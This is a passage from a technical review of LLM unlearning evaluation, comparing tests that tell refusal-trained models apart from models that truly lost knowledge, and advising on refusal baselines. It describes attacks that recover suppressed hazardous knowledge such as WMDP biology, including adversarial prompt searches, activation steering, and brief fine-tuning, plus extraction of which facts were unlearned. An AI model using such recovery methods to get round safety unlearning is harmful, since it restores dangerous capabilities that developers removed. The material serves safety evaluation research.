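The second row should be enough to separate a refusal-trained model from an ignorant one. A model suppressed by RMU or NPO can look ignorant in all of the first four rows, and further training may be needed to show that it still has the knowledge. The IDK+AP model that regained only 14% of its lost accuracy after arithmetic training didn't fit the expectation in the fifth row.

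### Open answers

A wrong open-ended answer is weak evidence of missing knowledge because a model can fail to give the right one for many other reasons. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Those researchers had measured forgetting with a "familiarity" score, based on GPT-4's judgments of how well the model continued passages about the books. The score fell by 77%. But when Lynch and colleagues asked short trivia questions about the books, the unlearned model did better than the original. They suspected that the familiarity score suited the unlearning method, which trained the model to replace the books' special terms with generic ones.

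The wording of the prompt matters too. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* found that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%, which is only possible when the starting score is very low. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore reports the highest accuracy across a varied set of prompts. This is safer than using one prompt, but the best of many scores will be slightly above chance even for a model that lacks the knowledge, so a never-trained model should be scored the same way for comparison. Many developers still don't test this thoroughly. According to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge is left.

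### Forced choice with refusal disallowed

In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can no longer refuse. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts both images and text, on photographs and biographies of invented people. They then asked 120 four-option questions about the people it was supposed to forget, first normally and then with an instruction to output only a letter from A to D.

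Chen and colleagues included two controls with unchanged weights in the comparison. They instructed one model to answer "I don't know" and steered the other by adding a refusal direction to its activations. Their own method, FASD, trains the model both to refuse and to make the true answer less likely.

| | Refusals, normal test | Accuracy, normal test | Accuracy, refusal disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
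| Before unlearning | 0% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| Told to say "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Steered towards refusal | 92.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| FASD | 70% | 5.0% | 15.8% |

The steered model seemed to know nothing in the normal test, but it picked the right letter for 55 of the 120 questions once it couldn't refuse. Forced choice therefore reveals some of the knowledge that a refusing model withholds, but it misses a lot. The steered model's weights still held all the original knowledge, yet its accuracy was 18 points lower than the original model's, a loss of nearly half the original's advantage over guessing. A refusal-trained model that loses 18 points in forced choice may likewise have lost no knowledge.

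Chen and colleagues also trained a version of FASD without the part that penalises the true answer, which makes it close to a refusal baseline. This version scored 50.0% when it couldn't refuse.

A score below 25% needs checking as well. If a model always ranked the true answer last, its accuracy would be zero, but anyone could recover the answer by picking its lowest-ranked option. Chen and colleagues recorded the rank of the correct option. After FASD, it came first on 19 questions, second on 36, third on 36 and last on 29, which is compatible with random ranking (p = 0.09). When they moved each option through all four positions, average accuracy rose to 27.7%, so the order of the options probably explains part of the low accuracy of 15.8%.

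Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between the score for the correct letter and the score for the highest-scoring wrong letter. It averaged +1.3 before unlearning, +0.2 with steering and −3.7 after FASD. A model that lacks the knowledge will usually score one of the three wrong options highest, so a negative gap alone isn't a sign of hidden knowledge. These tests give good evidence that FASD did more than teach refusal, but the researchers didn't fine-tune the model to see whether the knowledge came back.

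Yes-or-no questions are another way to rule out refusals, but they can mislead. Sun and colleagues tested WHP+, a successor to the Harry Potter method that trains a model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. They told the model to answer yes or no. It answered yes to every question about the person it was meant to forget, so it got all the true statements right and all the false ones wrong. An evaluator who asked only about true statements would have concluded that it remembered everything.

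On five-option questions, where guessing gets 20%, WHP+ lowered average accuracy from 74.3% to 36.7%. After WHP+, accuracy on the five pairs of people ranged from 18% to 72%, and the original model had scored only 49% on the pair at 72%. An average can therefore look like partial forgetting when a model protects some people well and others not at all.

The model trained with Sun and colleagues' own method scored 18.9% on the five-option questions, but its training had included questions of that kind. The yes-or-no test is fairer because its format was new to the model. Its answers on that test were close to maximally uncertain, with an average entropy of 0.65 out of a possible 0.69. It answered yes to 78% of the true statements and 58% to 75% of the false ones, depending on the set of false statements. The gap could mean that a little knowledge survived, but with only 23 true statements,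 it could also be chance.

The scoring rule can affect the result even when the questions stay the same. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and tested them on WMDP biology. The models largely returned to their original accuracy when scored by the most probable letter, but not when scored by the most probable answer text, where the NPO models fell especially short. The models evidently regained the ability to pick letters before, or without, regaining the ability to produce answers.

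Feng and colleagues also argue that some adversarial prompts can supply the answers themselves. Łucki and colleagues' automated search adds 100 tokens to every question, which can hold about 1,500 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions take up about 1,400 bits, at 2 bits per question. The prompt could therefore hold those answers, though this doesn't show that it did. The search used fewer than ten questions, so most of the answers would have had to come from the models that guided it.

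To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues made a copy of Llama-3.2-1B memorise the WMDP test and ran the search on that copy. The resulting prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of the gain may have come from better handling of multiple-choice questions, but none of it was recovered knowledge, because the original model had never undergone unlearning.

### The likelihood of the true answer

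Answer probability, the truth ratio and extraction strength all start from a supplied answer, so a refusal doesn't block them.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested which of these measures can be trusted. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on material that included the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, and 30 on similar material without them. For each measure, they calculated how often it rated a random model from the first group as more knowledgeable than a random model from the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The truth ratio scored 0.95, extraction strength 0.92, the plain probability of the answer 0.82, and ROUGE 0.79.

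None of these 60 models had been through unlearning or refusal training, so the figures show how well each measure detects knowledge that nothing is suppressing. This is much easier than detecting it in an unlearned model.

Dorna and colleagues then combined four of the best measures into one forgetting score: extraction strength, a related measure of memorised wording, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. A higher score means the model shows less sign of the knowledge. They applied the score to eight unlearning methods on TOFU.

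| | Forgetting score |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 |
| Plain IDK training | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 |
| RMU | 0.47 |
| NPO | 0.52 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 |

Plain IDK training left the score close to the original model's, while DPO, which also penalises the true answer, scored higher than NPO. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of refusal baseline differ. Each method got 27 tuning trials, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

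Likelihood tests can therefore expose plain IDK training, but they are less useful against methods that train directly on likelihood. SimNPO's score almost matches the retrained reference's. Removal would produce this match, but so would well-calibrated suppression. Scores far above 0.31 overshoot the reference.

### Readout from hidden layers

Evaluators can also look for the answer inside the model before later layers can override it, for example by training a probe on a layer's activations.

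Lynch and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer to two-option questions about Harry Potter. On the easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, which is good evidence that the unlearned model still computed the answers.

A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. Probing was also uninformative in the *OpenUnlearning* experiments, where the probed models scored very low on every measure, with no clear pattern.

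Positive results can mislead too, because the probe is trained and may learn the task instead of detecting knowledge in the model. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on half of WMDP's biology questions. The longest option is correct 46% of the time, and the activations probably carry information about the length of each option. The probe could learn to choose the longest option and score well above chance (25%) without using any biology knowledge. Testing it on the other half wouldn't reveal the problem, because those questions have the same pattern.

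The solution is to train an identical probe on a model that never learned the material and count only the difference between the two probes' results. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly compares the features in an unlearned model's second-to-last layer with those of multiple retrained models, since training involves chance. It finds that a model can appear from its outputs to have forgotten the forget set while its features still contain information about it.

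### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as the arithmetic problems described earlier, can bring back knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared this test with others on a larger scale. They made 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods and added one model released by other researchers. They ran five tests that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. They fine-tuned on either unrelated Wikipedia text or biology papers.

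Fine-tuning on unrelated text gave results similar to the simpler prompt-based tests, and the two tended to succeed on the same models. Fine-tuning on biology papers was stronger. The better of two runs recovered at least as much as the best prompt-based test on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a private set of prompts from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

The table shows some of the results on WMDP biology. ELM is the closest of the eight methods to refusal training.

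| | Before any test | After the best prompt test | After the best weight or activation test | Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

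The best test recovered the whole gap for ELM and 70% of it for RMU. Prompts alone would have recovered 30% for ELM and 18% for RMU. Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, which is too little to teach the subject from scratch. For six of the eight methods, a single step with 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

TAR looks like the exception because the best test recovered only 19% of the gap, but its low biology scores may reflect general damage rather than missing knowledge. Che and colleagues found that the TAR and gradient-difference models often struggled to write fluently, which is why their conversation scores are so low.

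### Fine-tuning on other facts from the same topic

Training on the same topic is a stronger test because it works directly against whatever suppresses that topic, but it can also teach the model the answers. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by fine-tuning an unlearned model on general encyclopedia-style information about Harry Potter. The model could then reproduce passages from the books word for word. Those passages weren't in the fine-tuning text, so the model must have kept them through unlearning.

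Deeb and Roger's test is a general version of this idea. They randomly split the forgotten facts into two sets, T and V, then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. The facts have to be independent. For example, one of their datasets contains the years of major 20th-century events, and learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't reveal that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

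They used four datasets:

- **Years:** the dates of the 20th-century events.
- **MMLU:** questions grouped into broad categories with little in common, so that T and V cover different subjects.
- **WMDP-Deduped:** 785 questions from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity sections. Deeb and Roger removed questions that resembled each other or tested a general skill.
- **Random Birthdays:** the invented birth years mentioned earlier, which Deeb and Roger first taught to the model by fine-tuning.

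Each dataset had five parts of 157 facts. Four of them formed T and the fifth was V.

The three methods tested, mostly on Llama-3-8B, were gradient difference, RMU, and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on false versions of each fact. The main results use settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain statements and the recovery test used multiple-choice questions, so a model that had only learned to avoid one format wouldn't pass.

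They measured success by a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}$$

The rate was at least 88% with every method for the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods hid most of the information and removed little of it.

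The recovery rate makes recovery look more complete than the share of the gap recovered does. If the original model scores 60% and unlearning lowers this to 30%, a recovery rate of 88% means the model returns to 88% of its original score, or about 53%, which recovers only 76% of the gap. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is still a recovery rate of 42%. Even so, recovering 76% of the gap would be far more than removal could explain.

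Deeb and Roger made the unlearning stronger to test whether the need to protect other knowledge had stopped the methods from removing more. On the Years dataset, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but training on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates. Removing the retain loss often made no difference either.

On the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answers were below 35%. Deeb and Roger also ran the test on a control model that had never learned the birthdays, and its accuracy was at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% would put these two methods near the control's accuracy, so they may have actually removed the birthdays.

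An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that the test seemed to recover the information. Its birthday list repeated some names with different birth years. A reviewer asked about duplicates, and the result changed after Deeb and Roger removed them.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so facts learned that way are easier to remove. Models learn about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning. A method that really removes facts about Basil's parents might therefore only hide what the model learned about viruses in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning on pretrained facts. However, they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and the small TOFU experiment in *Project Write Up* did recover fine-tuned facts after NPO.

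The comparison includes no NPO or refusal-trained model, so it doesn't show whether refusal training hides more or less knowledge than unlearning does. Both models would be easy to add.

Later work suggests the design is harder to apply than it first seemed. Feng and colleagues created 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on the remaining questions. There were ten questions per author, so some of this gain could come from the same author appearing in both the training and test questions, unless the split kept each author's questions together. Regularities in GPT-written questions could explain the rest. In either case, training on some TOFU facts can raise accuracy on others even in a model that never learned them. The test can still be useful, but the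 evaluator has to run it on a model never trained on the facts as well and subtract that model's gain, as the birthday control allows.

The form of the training text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that forgotten content comes back mainly when the training text has a similar sentence structure, and that topical relevance plays only a limited role. If so, other facts from the same topic are a good choice of training text partly because they tend to be phrased like the forgotten ones.

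### Relearning speed

The last test trains the model on the forgotten facts themselves and compares its learning speed with that of a model not previously trained on them. Deeb and Roger found that tests of relearning speed lacked this baseline.

Dorna and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{change in the retrained reference's score}}{\text{change in the unlearned model's score}}$$

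Both changes are measured after the same training on the forget set. If the reference gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, r is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model had retained some of the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 and use it to evaluate measures of forgetting. They take models that appear unlearned on a given measure, exclude any that have lost over 20% of their utility, and check whether the rest relearn faster than the reference.

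ROUGE received a grade of 0.48 and the truth ratio only 0.43, even though the truth ratio was the best at detecting unsuppressed knowledge. Extraction strength received 0.68 and did best overall. A model can therefore have the same truth ratios as a model that never learned the facts, and still relearn them unusually fast.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because training can make material hard to learn without removing it, as with *DETER*. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning the explicit training goal.

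The result can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) ran the comparison on image generators. After the same brief retraining, unlearned models produced less of the forgotten content than the retrained reference for handwritten digits, but more for celebrity faces. These aren't language models, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a result on TOFU will hold for WMDP.

### When nothing comes back

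The knowledge may still be there even if none of these tests recovers it. Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss it if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because training on some facts might not uncover the others.

A test can also fail because it uses the wrong format. Feng and colleagues took two models that had unlearned WMDP biology, one through multiple-choice questions and the other through scientific papers, and fine-tuned each on both kinds of text. The models tended to recover the knowledge from fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer trained the model could choose the wrong format and stop too early.

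Running the same test on a model known to be hiding the facts makes a failure more informative. To build such a model, Deeb and Roger taught it the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the part that had learned the birthdays couldn't change. They also required it to keep other people's birthdays, so that it couldn't just suppress the whole topic. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on those to keep. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays then brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

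The test can recover birthdays from at least one model that withholds them, so the earlier failure to recover them is stronger evidence that they were missing. The test may still miss birthdays that other models withhold in different ways.

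## Can one method remove knowledge and refuse as well?

When asked about the forgotten topic, a model unlearned with NPO or RMU often invents an answer or writes nonsense, whereas a refusal-trained model stays coherent but may retain the knowledge. Several newer methods try to remove the knowledge and also make the model tell the user that it can't help.

Refusal is easier to achieve than knowledge removal. *ICCU* adds written refusal rules at inference time and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With these rules, two models refused 93 to 97% of WMDP questions and only about 3% of MMLU questions. A method that combines refusal and removal therefore needs separate evidence that the knowledge is gone.

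### Using the model's own ignorance

Chat models can often say that they don't know something, for instance when asked for the capital of a made-up country. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, redirect forgotten questions to this existing behaviour. They collect prompts that the model already declines, either harmful requests or questions about fictitious things. They then compute the average difference between its activations on those prompts and on the forget set. With D for the declined prompts and $a$ for the activations at one layer, this difference is

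$$r = \mathbb{E}_D\left[a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_F\left[a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

and *TULIP* (2026) gives the training loss as

$$L_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left\lVert a_\theta(x) - a_{\text{ref}}(x) - c\,r\right\rVert + \mathbb{E}_R\left\lVert a_\theta(x) - a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\rVert$$

The first term shifts the activations on forget questions by c times r, and the second keeps the activations on retain questions unchanged. LUNAR resembles RMU, but it pushes activations towards a region where the model normally declines to answer, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. The basic version of LUNAR trains one weight matrix in a middle layer.

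Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR mainly on PISTOL, a benchmark of contracts between invented companies. The table shows how versions of Llama-2-7B answered a question about when one contract took effect, and how each method scored overall.

| | Answer | Deviation score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 06-02-1998 | |
| Retrained reference | 05-09-2002 | 34.1 |
| NPO | 05-09-2019 | 39.8 |
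| DPO with refusals | "I'm not sure what you're asking." | 22.8 |
| LUNAR | Replies that it cannot determine the date | 7.8 |

The deviation score is $100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$, where F and R are the word overlap with the correct answers on the forget and retain sets, so lower is better. The retrained reference's score is more than four times as high as LUNAR's. As with ROUGE on TOFU, word overlap favours refusals over invented answers. LUNAR's low score shows that it refuses well and damages little else. On TOFU, where LUNAR's refusals repeat words from the question, its lead over DPO on this model almost disappears (14.9 against 15.2).

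Shen and colleagues also ran four recovery tests on a version of LUNAR that changes several layers. They skipped the altered layers, reversed the shift in activations, rounded the weights to 4 bits and reworded the questions. The overlap with the forgotten answers stayed at or below 0.17 on all three models. None of these tests involved further training.

A small experiment in 2026 recovered much more from a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned PISTOL contracts with single-layer LUNAR. Before any intervention, the model answered about 5% of the forgotten questions correctly in one attempt, and about 30% in at least one of 16 attempts. Further training raised the single-attempt figure to 60%, but it rewarded answers for their overlap with the correct ones, so it may have taught the model some of them. Changing the activations instead, without access to the original model, raised the figure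 to 45%. This is better evidence that the knowledge remained, because the change supplied no contract details. Single-layer LUNAR therefore suppresses at least a good part of the knowledge rather than removing it. The experiment didn't cover the version that changes several layers, which may be harder to undo.

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) also takes its target from the original model. Fan and colleagues class it with the refusal methods, but Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, aim for coherent text of the kind a beginner might write. They run the original model on hazardous documents under two prompts, one describing the writer as an expert in the subject and the other as a novice. The target probability of each next token v is

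$$P_{\text{target}}(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P(v\mid\text{novice})}{P(v\mid\text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where η sets the strength of the change. Suppose a technical term and a vague word each have a probability of 0.2. Under the expert prompt they have 0.3 and 0.1, and under the novice prompt 0.1 and 0.3. With η = 1, the vague word becomes nine times as likely as the technical term. Fine-tuning then trains the model to match this target without either prompt. The idea is close to that of CUT, RMU's forerunner, except that CUT applied it to activations and ELM applies it to output probabilities.

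ELM works on larger models than most of the methods compared so far. It lowered the WMDP biology score of Llama-3-70B from 82.4% to 32.1% and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 82.7% to 32.7%. The Qwen model's MMLU score fell by two points. Unlike smaller models, these two did not need an extra loss term to keep their writing fluent.

The evidence on fluency is mixed. Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency by how predictable the text was to another language model, with lower scores meaning more fluent text. On Zephyr-7B, ELM scored 10.9, much better than RMU's 24.8 but worse than the original model's 6.0. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, RMU scored 3.0, better than both ELM (7.4) and the original model (3.6). RMU models sometimes repeat one word over and over, which is very easy to predict, so broken text can score well.

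In the recovery tests by Che and colleagues, described earlier, an ELM model's biology score returned to its original level. This isn't surprising, because ELM trains the new model to match the original model's imitation of a novice, and the original model still has the expert's knowledge while producing that imitation. Lee and colleagues found that a model retained Korean even after its outputs matched those of a model that had never learned it. ELM's training target only imitates ignorance, so matching it is unlikely to remove more knowledge.

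### Refusals that nobody trained

Sun and colleagues got refusals from a method with no refusals in its training data. DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions) starts by having the original model write 20 passages about a person. A language model turns these into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions, and nobody needs to know the correct answers. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{\text{forget}} \text{KL}\left(P_\theta \,\Vert\, U\right) + \sum_{\text{retain}} \text{KL}\left(P_\theta \,\Vert\, P_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

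where U gives every option the same probability. The second sum keeps the model's answers about 100 other people as they were.

After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a refusal rate of about 93%, compared with 9.2% after WHP+ and zero after NPO. When asked where Benedetto Varchi was born, it replied that it couldn't find any information on him. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 88.2%, but reaching that rate required more trainable weights.

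Sun and colleagues argue that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for a model to spread its probability evenly over so many questions. But a model could also satisfy the loss by no longer recognising the person's name, which could leave the facts in the weights. The reply about Varchi fits both explanations equally well. Fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others could help show which happened, but Sun and colleagues tested it only with questions.

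In their tests on harmless related questions, such as where the village of Rantzau is, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.2%, while the overlap between the model's open answers and the correct ones stayed at about 60%. The model apparently still knew the material but had become worse at choosing among options. Flattening can therefore lower a multiple-choice score without removing knowledge, so the low scores on the forgotten people are weaker evidence of removal.

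### Separate parts for forgetting and refusing

Other methods use one component to suppress the knowledge and another to produce the refusal. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang and colleagues measure the model's confidence with a quantity called energy:

$$E = -\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

$z_v$ is the score the model gives token v before converting it to a probability. High scores give a low energy, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has an answer. Training raises the energy on the forget set above one boundary and keeps the energy on the retain set below another. When somebody uses the model, the system calculates the energy of the draft answer and replaces the draft with a prewritten refusal if the energy exceeds a threshold.

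The refusal thus comes from a filter outside the weights, which is why it is always coherent. On TOFU, the filter caught every forget question put to Llama-3.1-8B, including those in jailbreak prompts. This is useful for a company that keeps its model private, but anyone with the weights could run the model without the filter.

Energy alone can't show whether the training removes the knowledge. Subtracting 10 from every token's score raises the energy by 10 but leaves every probability unchanged, so a model could cross the boundary and still give exactly the same answers.

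The training evidently did more than this. On the 10% forget set, the method scored 9.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for RMU and 6.1 for DPO. The score combines extraction strength, the truth ratio, ROUGE and the probability of a paraphrased answer. On WMDP biology, the method reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 25.7%, almost the same as RMU in that comparison, and the model's MMLU score fell by six points. But other RMU models have scored about as low on WMDP biology and still recovered nearly all their lost accuracy after brief fine-tuning.

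Yang and colleagues report that performance also held up after relearning. They attribute this to stable energy scores, which let the system keep refusing. That would explain why the filter still works, but testing whether the knowledge was removed requires setting the filter aside and checking whether the model's own answers have returned.

Chen and colleagues developed FASD (Forget-Aware Self-Distillation) for models that also take images. It trains the model's weights both to refuse and to suppress the fact. To teach refusal, they instruct a frozen copy of the original model that it has no information about the person, then train the new model to match the copy's next-token probabilities without seeing the instruction. The copy might still complete a name once the first part has appeared, so they also block the tokens of the true answer. To suppress the fact, they apply NPO's loss only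 to the words that carry it, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood".

Chen and colleagues also trained versions with one part removed. The accuracy below is for questions where the model couldn't refuse, and GPT-4o mini rated the refusals.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Forced-choice accuracy | Appropriate refusal (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.2% | |
| Suppression without refusal training | 58.3% | 1.1 |
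| Refusal training without suppression | 50.0% | 4.1 |
| Both | 15.8% | 4.4 |

The suppression part, meant to deal with the knowledge, lowered accuracy by only six points on its own. Refusal training alone lowered it by more, and only the combination produced the large drop. It doesn't look like one part simply removes the fact while the other supplies the reply.

A second result suggests that some of the knowledge survived. MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark Chen and colleagues used, includes a test with reworded questions and altered photographs of the same forgotten people. Accuracy on this test was 60.8% before unlearning and 40.0% after FASD, which left accuracy on the ordinary test at 5.0%. When only the questions were reworded, accuracy after FASD was 3.9%, so the altered photographs probably explain most of the gap. The overlap between the model's written answers and the correct ones also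 barely fell on the test with altered photographs, from 0.35 to 0.33. A model that refused would have scored close to zero, so this one seems to have kept answering. At least in this model, much of the forgetting and refusal that FASD produced seems to depend on particular pictures.

### Should an unlearned model refuse?

The argument for refusal is mainly that invented answers can mislead users. An invented contract date looks just like a real one, and somebody may act on it. A student who gets an invented fact about a virus can't tell that the model has undergone unlearning. If the model refuses instead, the student knows to look elsewhere. Shen and colleagues call the ability to refuse clearly "controllability" and want researchers to score it alongside forgetting.

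One objection is that a model that never learned the material might not refuse. Shen and colleagues aim to imitate a retrained model, which they say openly states that it can't answer, but their own retrained model made up a date. But this objection depends partly on the benchmark. They also observe that models are often much better at admitting ignorance before fine-tuning on a benchmark's facts than after. PISTOL and TOFU train a model to answer every question, so their retrained references may invent more answers than an ordinary chat model would.

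A refusal can also reveal what the developer removed. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) tested models unlearned with DPO, NPO and LUNAR, using only the models' written replies and a list of questions outside the forget set. When a model had forgotten a single person or contract, the researchers identified that person or contract in every run. They also reconstructed 86 to 95% of the forgotten questions on average, depending on the benchmark, although about a third or more of the questions they flagged were false alarms.

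Ordinary forgetting scores did not detect this. On PISTOL, the NPO models' answers had no overlap with the forgotten answers, yet Au and colleagues reconstructed 96% of the questions.

Refusing a question can itself reveal private information. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal discloses the link. The problem seems smaller for hazardous knowledge, because a developer can announce that a model won't help with biological weapons. But a pattern of very specific refusals could still show which facts the developer considers most dangerous.

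The leak depends on refusals about forgotten material looking different from the model's other refusals. The hardest case for Au and colleagues was LUNAR on Gemma-7B, which refused questions about a forgotten author much as it refused questions about anything else it didn't know. A developer could therefore unlearn the material first, test for removal, and only then train the model to admit ignorance in general. The refusals would reveal less, and they couldn't affect the earlier test.

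## How should a refusal baseline be built and reported?

Without a refusal baseline, a researcher can't tell whether an unlearning method does more than stop the model from answering. Of nine unlearning papers from 2026, only two include a model fine-tuned to refuse. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) includes one in its WMDP biology comparison, and *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares refusal training with two other kinds of unlearning.

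Three more papers come close. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* uses a refusal instruction as a control on TOFU, *TULIP* includes LUNAR, and *From Domains to Instances* (2026) includes ELM. The other four are *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), *CALIBURN* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026), and their main baselines are methods such as gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The nine papers are a small, non-random sample, and a refusal model in an appendix would change the count.

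### Turning documents into questions

WMDP's forget set consists of documents, so refusal training first requires writing questions about them. Łucki and colleagues kept documents of more than 1,000 characters, truncated longer ones to 15,000, and had an OpenAI model write ten four-option questions about each. They stopped at about 10,000 questions per collection, which means roughly 1,000 documents. For the hazardous biology papers, they used only the abstracts, which are more condensed. They identify the question writer as GPT-4 in the main text but as GPT-4o mini in the appendix. A paper should give the exact model, because a weaker one may write worse questions.

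Their instructions asked for questions about concepts that a person could answer without seeing the paper, and ruled out statistics. This is sensible because a model probably never knew how many patients were in a particular study, so refusing that question doesn't hide any knowledge. A stricter filter would keep only the questions that the original model answers correctly, but the resulting set would be smaller and easier. Researchers should also remove questions that closely match WMDP's own, since the forget set includes papers that the benchmark's writers used.

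The question format is harder to choose. Lettered options match the test, but with DPO they train the model directly on the letters that the test measures. Open questions avoid this and keep forced choice out of the training, so they seem better for the main baseline. A second baseline with lettered questions would show how much the format matters. *RULE* (2025) adds sentences with a blank to fill in, because a model that refuses a question may still complete a sentence containing the answer. Whatever the format, half the examples should have chat markers, as they did when Łucki and colleagues trained their final models.

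### Choosing the refusals

A single fixed refusal is easy to count in the output, but the model may learn little more than that string. Varying the refusals takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to use only one. Łucki and colleagues checked by hand that their 80 refusals varied, and picked one at random for each forget question.

Papers also differ in the reasons their refusals give. The 80 refusals cite guidelines, ethics, the law or a lack of ability, as in "Assisting with that is against my guidelines," and none states that the model doesn't know the answer. TOFU's replies do claim ignorance. This difference might affect how well the knowledge stays hidden, so every refusal baseline in a comparison should use the same list of refusals.

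### Teaching the model what to answer

A model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse everything. Łucki and colleagues therefore used a mix of 50% forget questions, 25% retain questions with their correct answers (mostly general biology for the biology model), and 25% ordinary chat conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset. With 10,000 forget questions, this mix requires about 5,000 examples of each of the other two kinds.

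The retain questions should be as close to the forget questions as safety allows. If the model is trained to refuse a question about a dangerous virus, it should also be trained to answer a similar question about the common cold. Otherwise it could learn to refuse any question that sounds like biology. The chat data are there to keep the model useful in conversations that look nothing like an exam.

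Even with this mixture, the effect spread beyond biology. The biology baseline scored 33.5% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, about the same as the baseline trained on cybersecurity itself (33.7%). The reverse effect was smaller, since the cybersecurity baseline still scored 57.0% on the biology questions. Using retain questions from several technical subjects might have prevented some of this.

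Training on thousands of close retain questions may partly work against the refusals, since ten were enough to bring back most of the hidden biology knowledge in the recovery tests. The questions are still worth including, but the unlearning method should get the same retain data. Łucki and colleagues did this for NPO, but the ready-made RMU model they downloaded had been trained on Wikitext instead.

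A paper should then report how often the baseline refuses new questions about the hazardous knowledge, harmless questions on closely related topics, and ordinary requests. If it rarely refuses the hazardous questions, it isn't a refusal baseline. If it often refuses the harmless related ones, it refuses too broadly, which MMLU can't reveal because its scoring ignores refusals.

### Why both IDK training and DPO are needed

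Plain IDK training only teaches a refusal, NPO only penalises the true answer, and DPO does both. If all three use the same questions and retain loss, the difference between plain IDK training and DPO approximates the effect of the penalty, and the difference between NPO and DPO approximates the effect of the refusals. Neither is exact, because DPO penalises the true answer less as the refusal becomes more likely.

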